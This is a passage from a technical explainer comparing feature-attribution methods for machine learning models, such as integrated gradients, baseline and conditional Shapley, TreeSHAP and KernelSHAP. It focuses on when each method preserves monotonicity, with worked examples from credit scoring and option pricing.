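All these methods charge users along routes from zero to the full demands, as the staged rule does for the two towns. In *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, Friedman shows that the scale-invariant methods come from scale-invariant routes, and the demand-monotonic methods from demand-monotonic routes. Routes along the edges have both properties, while the diagonal is only scale invariant and the serial route is only demand monotonic.

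Friedman and Moulin consider four axioms for methods that satisfy additivity and dummy. Two are scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The other two, average cost pricing and the upper bound axiom, apply when the goods are interchangeable, so that the cost depends only on the total quantity. Average cost pricing requires everyone to pay the same per unit, and the upper bound axiom caps what a user can owe. The serial rule provides such a cap, since Town A's bill would stay at 21.2 however much more Town B ordered.

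| Axiom | Random order (including Shapley–Shubik) | Aumann–Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | no | yes |
| Average cost pricing | no | yes | no |
| Upper bound | no | no | yes |

Each method's two axioms characterise it, except for random orders, where they characterise the whole family. No other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy. In particular, no method that satisfies additivity and dummy can satisfy both demand monotonicity and average cost pricing.

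### Why one method can't have both

Chen concludes that neither IG nor BShap meets all the monotonicity requirements and that we need modified or new methods. Friedman and Moulin's theorem suggests that no method will meet them all unless we give up something more basic. Chen doesn't make this connection, but we can derive the same conclusion in two steps without the theorem.

If a model depends only on the sum of its features and never falls as the sum rises, adding an amount to one feature has the same effect as adding it to another, so strong pairwise monotonicity holds in both directions. A method that always orders attributions per unit of distance from the baseline correctly must then make each feature's at least as large as the other's, and therefore equal. By efficiency, the features share the change in output in proportion to their distances from the baseline. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with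 explicand (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, the attributions must be 180 and 36. IG gives these values, while BShap gives 170 and 46.

The table gives the attribution for long delays in four simple scores, each of which is either 1 or 0. The baseline is no delays.

| The score is 1 if there is | One long, one short | Two long, one short |
|---|---|---|
| at least one long delay | 1 | 1 |
| at least one short delay | 0 | 0 |
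| at least one delay of either kind | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| at least one delay of each kind | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The first two rows follow from dummy and efficiency. The "either kind" score depends only on the total number of delays, so the proportional rule applies. The "each kind" score equals the sum of the first two scores minus the "either kind" score, so linearity gives attributions of $1 + 0 - 1/2$ in one column and $1 + 0 - 2/3$ in the other.

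Adding a second long delay lowers the attribution for long delays from 1/2 to 1/3, although the "each kind" score never falls when long delays increase. So any method that satisfies efficiency, linearity and dummy and always gets the order per unit right must violate demand monotonicity. The argument uses only the additivity part of linearity, and it doesn't use symmetry or unit invariance.

Raising a feature can lower its integrated gradients attribution even when the score is smooth and the inputs aren't restricted to whole numbers. If we replace the thresholds with the smooth curve $1 - e^{-s}$, the "each kind" score becomes $(1 - e^{-x_1})(1 - e^{-x_2})$. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 9 lowers its attribution from 0.23 to 0.10.

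Dropping efficiency or dummy would allow uninformative methods. Without efficiency, a method could give every feature zero and satisfy all the other conditions. Without dummy, a method could always divide the change in output in proportion to each feature's distance from its baseline value, regardless of how the model uses the features. This would satisfy both monotonicity requirements for a model that is non-decreasing in every feature, with the explicand above the baseline. Dropping linearity looks more promising, and the argument doesn't rule it out. But the attributions for an average of many models, such as the trees in a random forest, might then not equal the average of the individual models' attributions.

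Adding unit invariance narrows the choice to IG. Sundararajan and Najmi call the proportional rule for sums proportionality, and state that IG is the only method that combines it with linearity, dummy, unit invariance and symmetry. Their proof relies on the faulty reduction to cost sharing, but for polynomial models we can avoid it. A change of units turns a weighted sum such as $3x_1 + 2x_2$ into a plain sum, so the proportional rule extends to all sums with positive weights. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of such sums, up to a constant. For example,

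$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12x_1^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2,$$

where dummy and efficiency take care of the last two terms. Linearity then fixes the attributions for every polynomial, and since IG satisfies all these conditions, they must be IG's.

For a particular model, though, both properties may hold. Take logistic regression, where the predicted probability is an increasing function of a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are positive and no feature is below its baseline. With $d_i$ for the distance of feature $i$ from its baseline, IG gives

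$$IG_i = \frac{w_i d_i}{\sum_j w_j d_j}\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x')\bigr).$$

When feature $i$ rises, its share of the weighted sum and the change in output both rise, so its attribution can't fall. A lender with a model like this can use IG and keep both properties.

### The case for each property

Demand monotonicity matters most when someone compares explanations over time. A borrower who misses another payment and gets an updated explanation would reasonably expect the attribution to missed payments not to fall. With IG, it can fall even if the baseline and the rest of the record stay the same.

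Chen's example of capped risk was meant to show that demand monotonicity isn't always desirable, but it doesn't support IG. For two long and two short delays, Chen would give both kinds 0.15, while IG and BShap both give the long delays 0.2 and the short ones 0.1.

A better argument for IG is that its attributions can stay the same when a lender splits one feature into several. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* shows that, for whole-number demands, this method is the only one satisfying additivity and dummy under which users never gain by splitting or merging their consumption. Suppose a score is 1 for anyone with at least one late payment or credit application, and an applicant has two late payments and one application. BShap gives late payments 1/2. If the lender instead records one late card payment and one late mortgage payment as separate features, BShap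 divides the credit among three features, and late payments get 2/3 in total. If we extend the score to fractional counts as $\min(s, 1)$, where $s$ is the total count, IG gives late payments 2/3 either way.

The diagonal is also less likely to pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data. Chen and Gao compare a day in August 2008, when the stock index was about 1,270 and volatility was 0.23, with a day that November, when the index was 756 and volatility was 0.81. BShap requires option prices at a high index with high volatility and at a low index with low volatility, but their data contain neither combination. The diagonal runs close to some of the data. If the region covered by the data is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, IG's path stays inside it.

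On the other hand, IG evaluates the model at fractional counts, such as 1.4 late payments, which no borrower has. It also needs slopes, and a decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps. The slopes are zero wherever they exist, so IG would attribute nothing to any feature even when the prediction changes a lot. Feng and colleagues mention one attempt to extend IG to models with jumps, but it just applies BShap at each jump.

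In their simulations with neural networks, the two methods' results did not differ especially much, even for a model with several curved interactions. They recommend BShap as the more widely applicable method because so many models for tabular data use trees. A lender with boosted trees can't use ordinary IG, even if it cares more about the order per unit than about demand monotonicity.

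## Do other Shapley variants preserve monotonicity?

Whether a Shapley variant preserves monotonicity depends on how it replaces the absent features. Averaging BShap over many baselines preserves demand monotonicity. Conditional Shapley predicts the absent features from the present ones, so raising a feature can lower its attribution even in a simple linear model. This distinction matters for lenders that use tree models, because the standard software for explaining them has one mode that preserves demand monotonicity and another that may not.

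### Predicting the absent features

The payoff in conditional Shapley is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

the average prediction over people who share the explicand's values for the features in $S$. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP, now the best-known Shapley method for models, this way in 2017.

Sundararajan and Najmi use only three equally common rows of data to show what can go wrong. Their model, $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, increases with both features.

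| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the explicand is (1, 0) and feature 2 then rises to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi give only the signs of feature 2's attributions, but we can work out the numbers from the payoffs:

| Known features | Payoff for (1, 0) | Payoff for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 67.33 | 67.33 |
| feature 1 | 100.5 | 100.5 |
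| feature 2 | 100 | 51 |
| both | 100 | 101 |

For (1, 0), feature 2 contributes 32.67 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is about 16.1. For (1, 1), it contributes −16.33 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is about −7.9. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) therefore raises the output by 1 but lowers the attribution by 24 and changes its sign.

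The cause is the correlation between the features. The only row with $x_2 = 0$ has $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2 = 0$ implies that the output is 100. Among the rows with $x_2 = 1$, only half have $x_1 = 1$. Feature 2's attribution therefore includes what its value implies about feature 1, which has a hundred times the effect on the output. If we add a fourth row, (0, 0), the correlation disappears, and the attributions become −0.5 and 0.5.

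We can see how strong the correlation has to be by working out the change for any model $ax_1 + bx_2$. When $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1 and $x_1$ stays fixed, feature 2's conditional attribution changes by

$$b + \frac{a}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 1] - \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 0]\bigr).$$

The first term is the model's response, and the second comes from the data. In the example, the sum is $1 + 50 \times (0.5 - 1) = -24$.

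If the two features have the same spread and a linear relationship with correlation $\rho$, the change per unit is $b + a\rho/2$. With $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, this is negative when the correlation is below −0.4. Suppose a lender's model adds 5 points for each missed payment and 1 for each credit application, and people who miss payments tend to apply for credit less often. If the correlation is −0.5, each additional application lowers the attribution for applications by a quarter of a point.

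### Credit for unused features

When the model ignores a feature ($b = 0$ in the formula), the feature's attribution still changes by $a\rho/2$ per unit, which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated. Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme example, in which the model is $x_2^2$ and nearly all the data consist of the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal numbers. For a very rare row, (5, 5), knowing either feature is enough to identify the row and raises the payoff from about 2.5 to 25. Each feature therefore gets 11.25, although the model doesn't use feature 1.

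Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. BShap gave them zero. They warn that in a fairness audit, non-zero attributions to unused features could make a model look sensitive to a characteristic it never uses. However, they found no significant failures of demand monotonicity in the diabetes study, so the three-row example shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

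Conditional Shapley is also hard to compute. In real data, the applicant may not share an exact value of any feature with anyone else. Any single feature then identifies the applicant, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets the whole gap, and averaging over orderings makes all the attributions equal. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over people with similar values instead, but the attributions depended on how similar the values had to be.

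Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared six classes of estimation methods in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Methods that assume a family of distributions were generally the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend generative models or regressions similar in form to the predictive model. Two analysts with the same model and data could therefore reasonably choose different methods and get different attributions.

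### Averaging over baselines

Random-baseline Shapley draws whole baselines $X'$ from a set of background data, such as past applicants, and averages the BShap attributions. This is the same as using the payoff

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X'_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

Many papers call it marginal or interventional Shapley. The absent features keep the same distribution whatever the values of the present ones.

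Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging BShap attributions over baselines preserves demand monotonicity. When a monotonic feature rises, its BShap attribution can't fall for any baseline, so the average can't fall either. In the three-row data, feature 2 averages 2/3, and its random-baseline attribution rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

The guarantee that no other attribution increases by more than the rising feature's also holds for each baseline, and therefore for the average over baselines. A lender who ranks reasons for refusal by signed attribution can rely on it as long as the background data stay the same. If the data change between two explanations, even demand monotonicity can fail. With $f(x) = x$, if an applicant moves from 4 to 5 while the background average moves from 5 to 7, the attribution falls from −1 to −2.

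The sign of an attribution is less straightforward, because it can be negative even when the model is increasing and the feature is above one of its baselines. Let $f(x) = x$ again, with two background values, 0 and 10. An explicand of 4 gets an attribution of 4 against the baseline of 0 and −6 against the baseline of 10, for an average of −1. The negative sign is reasonable because 4 is below the background average of 5.

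A feature value above the background average can still have a negative attribution. With $f(x) = x^2$ and the same background values, an explicand of 6 has an attribution of $36 - 50 = -14$. A feature in a monotonic model is guaranteed a nonnegative attribution only if its value is at least as high as every value in the background data.

The order of two features' total attributions is also harder to guarantee with background data. With a single baseline, strong pairwise monotonicity ensures the right order if the more important feature is at least as far above its baseline as the other feature is above its own. The same guarantee with background data would require this condition to hold for every row.

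If the features are independent, conditional and random-baseline Shapley coincide, because knowing some features reveals nothing about the others and both payoffs average over the same distribution. Conditional Shapley then also satisfies demand monotonicity. Sarpong and Commey write that the two payoffs agree only under independence. This is right if the payoffs must agree for every model, but for a particular model they may agree without independence.

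Some methods make the features independent by drawing each absent feature separately from its own column of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give different results from drawing whole rows. Suppose half the rows are (0, 0), half are (1, 1), and the model is $x_1x_2$. The average output is 0.5 with whole rows but 0.25 with separate draws. The model outputs 1 for the explicand (1, 1), so its attributions add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws. Both methods are averages of BShap, so both are demand monotonic.

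### The two modes of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, the most common method for explaining individual predictions of tree models, has an interventional mode and a path-dependent mode. The interventional mode computes random-baseline Shapley values using the background data the user supplies, so it is demand monotonic. With a single background row, it gives BShap.

The path-dependent mode needs no background data. It sends the explicand down each tree, following the explicand's branch at splits on present features. When a split uses an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. In correspondence with Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg said this implicitly assumes that features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

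In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show that this mode generally estimates neither random-baseline nor conditional Shapley values, even with a very large data set. They also construct two trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from this mode.

The order of the splits can decide whether demand monotonicity holds. Take $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ again, with both features either 0 or 1. Suppose the training data have four rows at (1, 0), four at (0, 1), one at (0, 0) and one at (1, 1). A tree with four leaves can compute this model by splitting on either feature first. Feature 2 then gets these attributions:

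| Method | Explicand (1, 0) | Explicand (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | 14.65 | −14.35 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on feature 2 first | 14.5 | −14.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on feature 1 first | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Interventional, all ten rows as background | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the tree splits on feature 2 first, the weights for feature 1 come only from training rows with the same value of feature 2, so they reflect the correlation between the two features, much as conditional Shapley values do. If the tree splits on feature 1 first, the weights for feature 1 come from all the training rows.

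A standard algorithm would split on feature 1 first here, since it matters far more. But a random forest chooses each split from a random subset of the features, so the less important feature will sometimes come first. Constraining the model to be monotonic doesn't rule out either tree, because both compute a monotonic function.

Users can end up in the path-dependent mode without choosing it. According to its current documentation, SHAP, the main software package, defaults to "auto", which selects the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Version 0.47, released in March 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026), introduced this default, so descriptions of the interventional mode as the default, including the one by Filom and colleagues, are out of date. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode by default.

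Anyone who wants demand monotonicity from these packages should select the interventional mode and supply the same background rows each time. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

### Estimates from samples

The theorems so far concern exact attributions. For a model with 30 features, exact BShap needs more than a billion hybrids, so for models other than trees people usually estimate it from a sample.

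The simplest estimate uses random orders of the features. Feng and colleagues point to a method of this kind by Castro, Gómez and Tejada. For each sampled order, the features switch to their explicand values one at a time, and a feature's estimate is its average marginal contribution across the orders. With 30 features, one order takes only 31 model runs.

This estimate is demand monotonic if we use the same orders before and after the feature's value rises. The proof for exact BShap shows that no individual term can fall, so the result holds even with a single sampled order. For random-baseline Shapley, we must also keep the same sampled baselines.

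If we sample new feature orders for each estimate, a feature's estimated attribution can fall by chance when its value rises. Suppose the toy credit score $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is missed payments and $x_2$ is applications, is used for an applicant with two applications and a baseline of zero. Two missed payments contribute 4 if they switch from the baseline first and 8 if they switch second, while three contribute 6 or 12. The exact attribution averages both orders, so it rises from 6 to 9. But if we sample one order per estimate, we might get 8 for two missed payments and 6 for three.

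Reusing the sampled orders doesn't guarantee that the ranking of reasons is preserved. Suppose the applicant has three applications, and the only sampled order switches missed payments first. Another missed payment then adds 2 points to the attribution for missed payments and 3 to the attribution for applications. With exact values, the attribution for applications could not have increased more than the attribution for missed payments, but that result depends on averaging over both orders of the two features.

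KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, samples coalitions instead of orders. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts each coalition's payoff from the features it contains. The coefficients are the attributions, and they must add up to the full gap. If the regression covers all the coalitions, it gives the exact Shapley values.

The known guarantees for smaller samples are about accuracy. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) reports that the original estimator is provably consistent in the statistical sense (unrelated to the consistency axiom), so it approaches the correct values as the sample grows. The paper also gives an unbiased alternative, but recommends the original because its bias is negligible and it converges faster. Neither consistency nor unbiasedness prevents an attribution from falling in a particular sample, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*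 (2026) notes that practical samples often contain only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

A small example shows that KernelSHAP isn't demand monotonic in general, even with the same coalitions each time. Let the model be $x_1x_2x_3$, with a baseline of zero and features 2 and 3 both equal to 1 in the explicand. Suppose the sample contains only the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Both have a payoff of zero because one feature is missing, so the regression has to satisfy

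$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0, \qquad \phi_1 + \phi_3 = 0, \qquad \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = x_1.$$

The only solution is $\phi_1 = -x_1$ and $\phi_2 = \phi_3 = x_1$. Raising feature 1 from 1 to 2 therefore lowers its estimated attribution from −1 to −2, while its exact attribution rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

The problem also occurs beyond this three-feature example, whose sample is smaller than anyone would use. A common improvement is to sample each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. This prevents the failure for three features but not for four. For the model $x_1x_2x_3(1 - x_4)$, with features 2 to 4 equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, a sample of {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and their complements gives an estimate of $-x_1/2$ for feature 1, whereas the exact value is $x_1/12$. In each example, the payoff of a coalition that includes feature 1 has a negative weight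 in that feature's coefficient, which can't happen when we average marginal contributions over orders.

Large samples should make such failures rare, since the estimates approach exact values that are monotonic. If a small change in a feature seems to lower its KernelSHAP attribution, the first check should be whether a larger sample removes the effect.

### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to BShap is that it relies on the model's output for unrealistic hybrid inputs, as does random-baseline Shapley. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley, argues that this output has little practical relevance because no such feature combinations appeared in the training data.

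To compare option prices in August and November 2008, for example, BShap needs two combinations that never occurred in Chen and Gao's data: a low index with low volatility and a high index with high volatility. They are missing because volatility tends to rise when share prices fall (the leverage effect). Strike price and maturity vary widely within a day, but each of the 253 trading days has only one volatility figure, so the 124,000 records cover few combinations of volatility and index level.

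If only the index and volatility differ between the two days, every marginal contribution compares an observed combination with an unobserved one. Suppose the model overprices the option by 20 at the low index with low volatility and underprices it by 20 at the high index with high volatility. The attribution for the index is then 20 too high, and the attribution for volatility is 20 too low. These errors cancel in the total, so checking that the attributions add up won't reveal them. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal them either. Chen and Gao's network for call options had a typical error of 3.73 on held-out records, but those records came from the same trading days as the training data.

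Chen and Gao propose an axiom that forbids a method from using inputs outside the region of the training data when that region is convex. BShap violates it, and they advise against using BShap when it would need such inputs, as in a financial crisis. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom but isn't demand monotonic.

Conditional Shapley avoids the unobserved combinations by averaging over the volatilities that accompanied a low index, which were high, when the index is low and volatility is absent. But the leverage effect, the same correlation that makes BShap's hybrids unrealistic, can then make conditional Shapley lose monotonicity, as the correlation in the three-row data did. A call option is worth more when volatility is higher, but high volatility is also a sign that the index is low, which makes the call worth less. For a call whose price depends mostly on the index, the conditional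 attribution for volatility could therefore fall as volatility rises.

### Why it helps if the model is monotonic everywhere

Unrealistic hybrids are less of a problem if the model is monotonic for every possible input. Its output for a hybrid may still be inaccurate, but switching a feature can't move it in the wrong direction.

Monotonicity also limits how wrong the model's output for a hybrid can be. If the model is non-decreasing in every feature and no feature of the explicand is below its baseline value, each hybrid lies between the baseline and the explicand, so the model's output for it lies between its outputs for those two inputs. Each attribution is therefore at least zero and at most the difference between those two outputs.

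The limits are looser when some features rise and others fall. For the call option in the 2008 comparison, a fully monotonic model would have to price the low index with low volatility no higher than either observed combination, and the high index with high volatility no lower than either. This fixes the signs of both attributions but puts no upper limit on the price at high index and high volatility. Chen and Gao used ordinary networks without monotonicity constraints, so even the signs weren't guaranteed.

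A model that is monotonic only on its data lacks this protection. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) fitted networks to noisy samples from a function of one variable and left gaps in the data. Unconstrained networks became non-monotonic and sometimes behaved unpredictably in the gaps. Beyond the end of the data, the last one or two noisy points largely determined their direction. The paper's constrained network stayed monotonic even there. Data with many features has far more gaps, and BShap's hybrids often fall into them.

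The way a developer enforces monotonicity therefore matters. scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, lets users mark features as increasing or decreasing before it fits boosted trees. This restricts the trees themselves, so monotonicity also holds for hybrids. *DIM* (2025) instead penalizes a neural network during training when its predictions for the training samples violate monotonicity. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) had already noted that an earlier method, which enforced monotonicity on sampled pairs of inputs, guaranteed nothing for other inputs. Developers who use penalties could add random hybrids to the sample, which should make violations there less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

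Even a strict constraint can't make an impossible record meaningful, such as one with more long payment delays than delays in total.

### The current dispute

Researchers still disagree about which variant is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that conditional Shapley has become standard, and doesn't consider the alternative. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) says that SHAP's creators switched to the marginal payoff because of its causal interpretation, and that the most common packages use it. The second account seems closer to practice, although it omits the path-dependent default for trees.

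Conditional Shapley is most defensible when we want to know what we can infer about the prediction from a feature's value. In the three-row data, someone who knows nothing about a row should expect an output of 67, and should raise that to 100 on learning that $x_2 = 0$. An attribution of 16.1 summarizes that information sensibly, but it is a poor guide to how the model responds to feature 2, which is what monotonicity is about. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes a similar distinction for unused features, which are guaranteed zero attribution only under the interventional version. Chen chooses BShap for financial models because it preserves more of the axioms than other variants.

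When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can disagree about which one matters more, so the ranking may change each time a lender refits the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that switching to conditional Shapley doesn't fix this if the two features have equal effects. Its experiments are weaker evidence, because they used the SHAP package's interventional mode, not conditional Shapley.

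People who read explanations may not share the theorists' worry about unrealistic inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, analysts rated the version that draws each absent feature separately as the clearest, although it produces the most unrealistic hybrids because it ignores even the correlations among absent features. The paper suggests that people may find explanations of the model's own logic easier to follow than ones that depend on complex distributions. A clear explanation isn't necessarily accurate, but this version's explanations are at least demand monotonic, so a reader who expects another missed payment to count for more won't see the attribution for missed payments fall.

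## What is guaranteed when the model changes instead of the input?

Suppose switching a feature from its baseline value to its explicand value adds at least as much to a new model's output as to an old model's, regardless of which other features have already been switched. Then the feature's BShap attribution is at least as large in the new model. A lender can use this guarantee to compare explanations before and after refitting its credit-scoring model. The guarantee follows from strong monotonicity, a property from cooperative game theory that is also used in a different proof that the Shapley value is unique.

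### Young's theorem

The economist H. Peyton Young studied strong monotonicity in *Monotonic Solutions of Cooperative Games* (1985). It compares two games, $v$ and $w$, with the same players. If

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ge w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)$$

for every coalition $S$ without player $i$, then the player must get at least as much in $v$ as in $w$. The Shapley value satisfies this because it averages these differences with the same weights in both games. Young proved that no other efficient and symmetric method does.

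The proof uses the fact that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games must receive the same attribution in both, because the inequality holds in both directions. A player's attribution can therefore depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

With two players, this is nearly enough to determine the attributions. Under the toy credit score, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, an applicant with two missed payments and two applications scores 10. Missed payments contribute 4 points if they switch first and 8 if they switch second. In a game with two interchangeable players who are worth 4 each alone and 12 together, each player also contributes 4 or 8, and gets 6 by symmetry and efficiency. Missed payments make the same contributions, so they must also get 6, which leaves 4 points for applications.

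For more players, we can write any game as a weighted sum of simple games, each with value 1 if everyone in some group is present and 0 otherwise. A player outside a group contributes nothing to that group's game, so removing that game from the sum doesn't change the player's attribution. If we already know the attributions for all games with fewer terms, we also know the attribution of every player who is missing from at least one group. The remaining players belong to every group, so they are interchangeable and share what is left equally.

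Shapley's axioms included linearity and dummy, but Young's theorem assumes neither. Someone who sees no reason for attributions to add up across models can therefore still derive the Shapley value from Young's axioms.

### Consistency in machine learning

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought strong monotonicity into machine learning under the name consistency. Their version compares two models at the same explicand $x$. They combine it with local accuracy, which corresponds to efficiency, and missingness, which gives zero attribution to any feature absent from the explicand. They state that only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties.

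Consistency doesn't cover raising a feature's value, because it holds the explicand fixed. Conditional Shapley is consistent, yet raising feature 2 in the three-row data lowered that feature's attribution. Strong monotonicity did not require the attribution to rise, because feature 2's contribution when it came first had also fallen. With BShap, raising a monotonic feature can't lower any of its marginal contributions, so demand monotonicity follows from applying strong monotonicity to the games before and after the change.

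Consistency rules out some popular methods. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that the Saabas method for decision trees fails it. That method follows the explicand down the tree and credits the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature used there.

Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A score is 12 if both are yes and 0 otherwise, and the tree splits on feature 2 first. For an explicand with both features at yes, the average rises from 3 to 6 after the split on feature 2 and to 12 after the split on feature 1, so feature 1 gets 6. Now add 2 points whenever feature 1 is yes. The refitted tree splits on feature 1 first, and the average rises from 4 to 8 after that split and to 14 after the split on feature 2. Feature 1's attribution therefore falls from 6 to 4, although its effect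 has grown. Its Shapley value for the same payoffs rises from 4.5 to 5.5.

A consistent method also can't depend on how a model computes its output. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, does depend on this because it applies the Shapley value to one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature going from 0 to 1. Feature 1 gets 1/4 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but 1/2 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. Both networks compute the same function, so the marginal contributions are the same.

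### Can symmetry be dropped?

Young's theorem requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee omit it from theirs because they argue that consistency implies it. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the same product and a method that always switches the features in the order 1, 2, 3, giving each its marginal contribution. The product stays at zero until the last switch, so the attributions are 0, 0 and 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The method satisfies local accuracy and missingness. It is also consistent, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution and can't fall if all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same.

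*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by David van Batenburg, gives a counterexample with two features. The output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both. Attribution by a fixed order gives one feature 2 and the other 1, although they are interchangeable. Van Batenburg also finds the error in Lundberg and Lee's proof, where a step that swaps the two features already assumes symmetry.

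Without symmetry, a method can have all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties without being linear. One counterexample with two features always gives feature 1 the larger of its two marginal contributions and feature 2 the smaller of its own. The order that produces the larger contribution for feature 1 also produces the smaller one for feature 2, so the attributions add up correctly. A feature's attribution also can't fall when its contributions rise. For the toy score with one missed payment and two applications, missed payments would get 4 and applications 2, instead of 3 each.

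Adding symmetry back can create a contradiction if the explicand lacks a feature. Suppose the output is 1 with either of two features and 0 with neither, and the explicand has only feature 1. Missingness requires feature 2 to get an attribution of zero. If symmetry applies to both features, feature 1 must also get zero, but local accuracy requires it to get 1.

Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry to features that are present in the explicand, and restricts the comparison in consistency to coalitions of those features. This makes consistency more demanding, because it now applies no matter how the two models differ on other coalitions. He proves that the Shapley value is the only method with local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. If no feature is missing, as is usual with BShap, the restrictions make no difference.

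The thesis also corrects the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, whose printed weights give attributions that don't add up to the right total. Even with no missing features, the weight for the full coalition would contain the factorial of −1. The standard Shapley formula and SHAP values computed with it are unaffected. However, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the faulty uniqueness claim without requiring symmetry.

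### From games to models

To apply strong monotonicity to BShap, suppose two models $f$ and $g$ satisfy

$$f(x_i, r) - f(x'_i, r) \ge g(x_i, r) - g(x'_i, r)$$

for every setting $r$ of the other features. Chen and Guo call the resulting guarantee first-order monotonic dominance: the attribution of feature $i$ must be at least as large in $f$ as in $g$.

Chen and Gao derive the guarantee from the difference between the models, $h = f - g$. If switching feature $i$ to its explicand value never lowers $h$, the feature's attribution for $h$ can't be negative. By linearity, that attribution is $\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)$, so the feature's attribution for $f$ is at least as large as its attribution for $g$. Neither $f$ nor $g$ has to be monotonic.

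For example, doubling the interaction in the toy score added $h = x_1x_2$, which was worth 2 points. The attribution for missed payments rose by half of that, or 1 point.

If we state the condition in terms of slopes, whether a steeper slope raises or lowers the attribution depends on whether the explicand is above or below the baseline. With a baseline of 3 and an explicand of 1, the model $2x$ gives an attribution of −4 and the model $x$ gives −2. The steeper model's attribution is lower, though larger in absolute value.

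Chen and Gao compare assets that share only some features, such as a bond and an option that both depend on interest rates, by giving each asset's model the other's features as unused inputs. This works only if adding an unused feature doesn't change the other attributions, a property they call generalized dummy. Their argument applies to any method that satisfies linearity, generalized dummy and average individual monotonicity, including integrated gradients. With such a method, if one asset is always more sensitive to interest rates than another, an investor who buys the first and sells the second will see that some interest-rate exposure remains.

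The classes of a single classifier can also serve as the two models. In Chen and Guo's description of "a leading AI lending marketplace", we can check the condition in both contexts:

| Word added | Change in technology probability | Change in finance probability |
|---|---|---|
| "AI", without "lending" | +0.58 | −0.13 |
| "AI", with "lending" | +0.51 | −0.49 |
| "lending", without "AI" | −0.19 | +0.66 |
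| "lending", with "AI" | −0.26 | +0.30 |

"AI" always does more for technology than for finance, so its attribution must be higher for technology, and it is (0.55 against −0.31). The opposite holds for "lending" (−0.22 against 0.48). For Amazon and Coca-Cola, Chen and Guo don't print the hybrids' outputs. The larger attribution of "earnings" for Coca-Cola is consistent with dominance, but doesn't prove that "earnings" has a larger effect in both contexts.

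Dominance also doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its rank. Raising one feature's input can't make another feature's BShap attribution rise by more than its own, but refitting the model can change every feature's effect at once. Missed payments could therefore move down a lender's list of reasons even though their attribution has risen.

### Why conditional Shapley can fail

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional Shapley can violate the model-level property even when the features are independent. In their example, feature 1 is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and feature 2 is equally likely to be 1 or 2. They compare $\sqrt{x_1} + x_2$ with $x_1 + x_2$, which is steeper in feature 1 throughout this range. For the explicand (2, 2), feature 1 gets its own term minus the average of that term:

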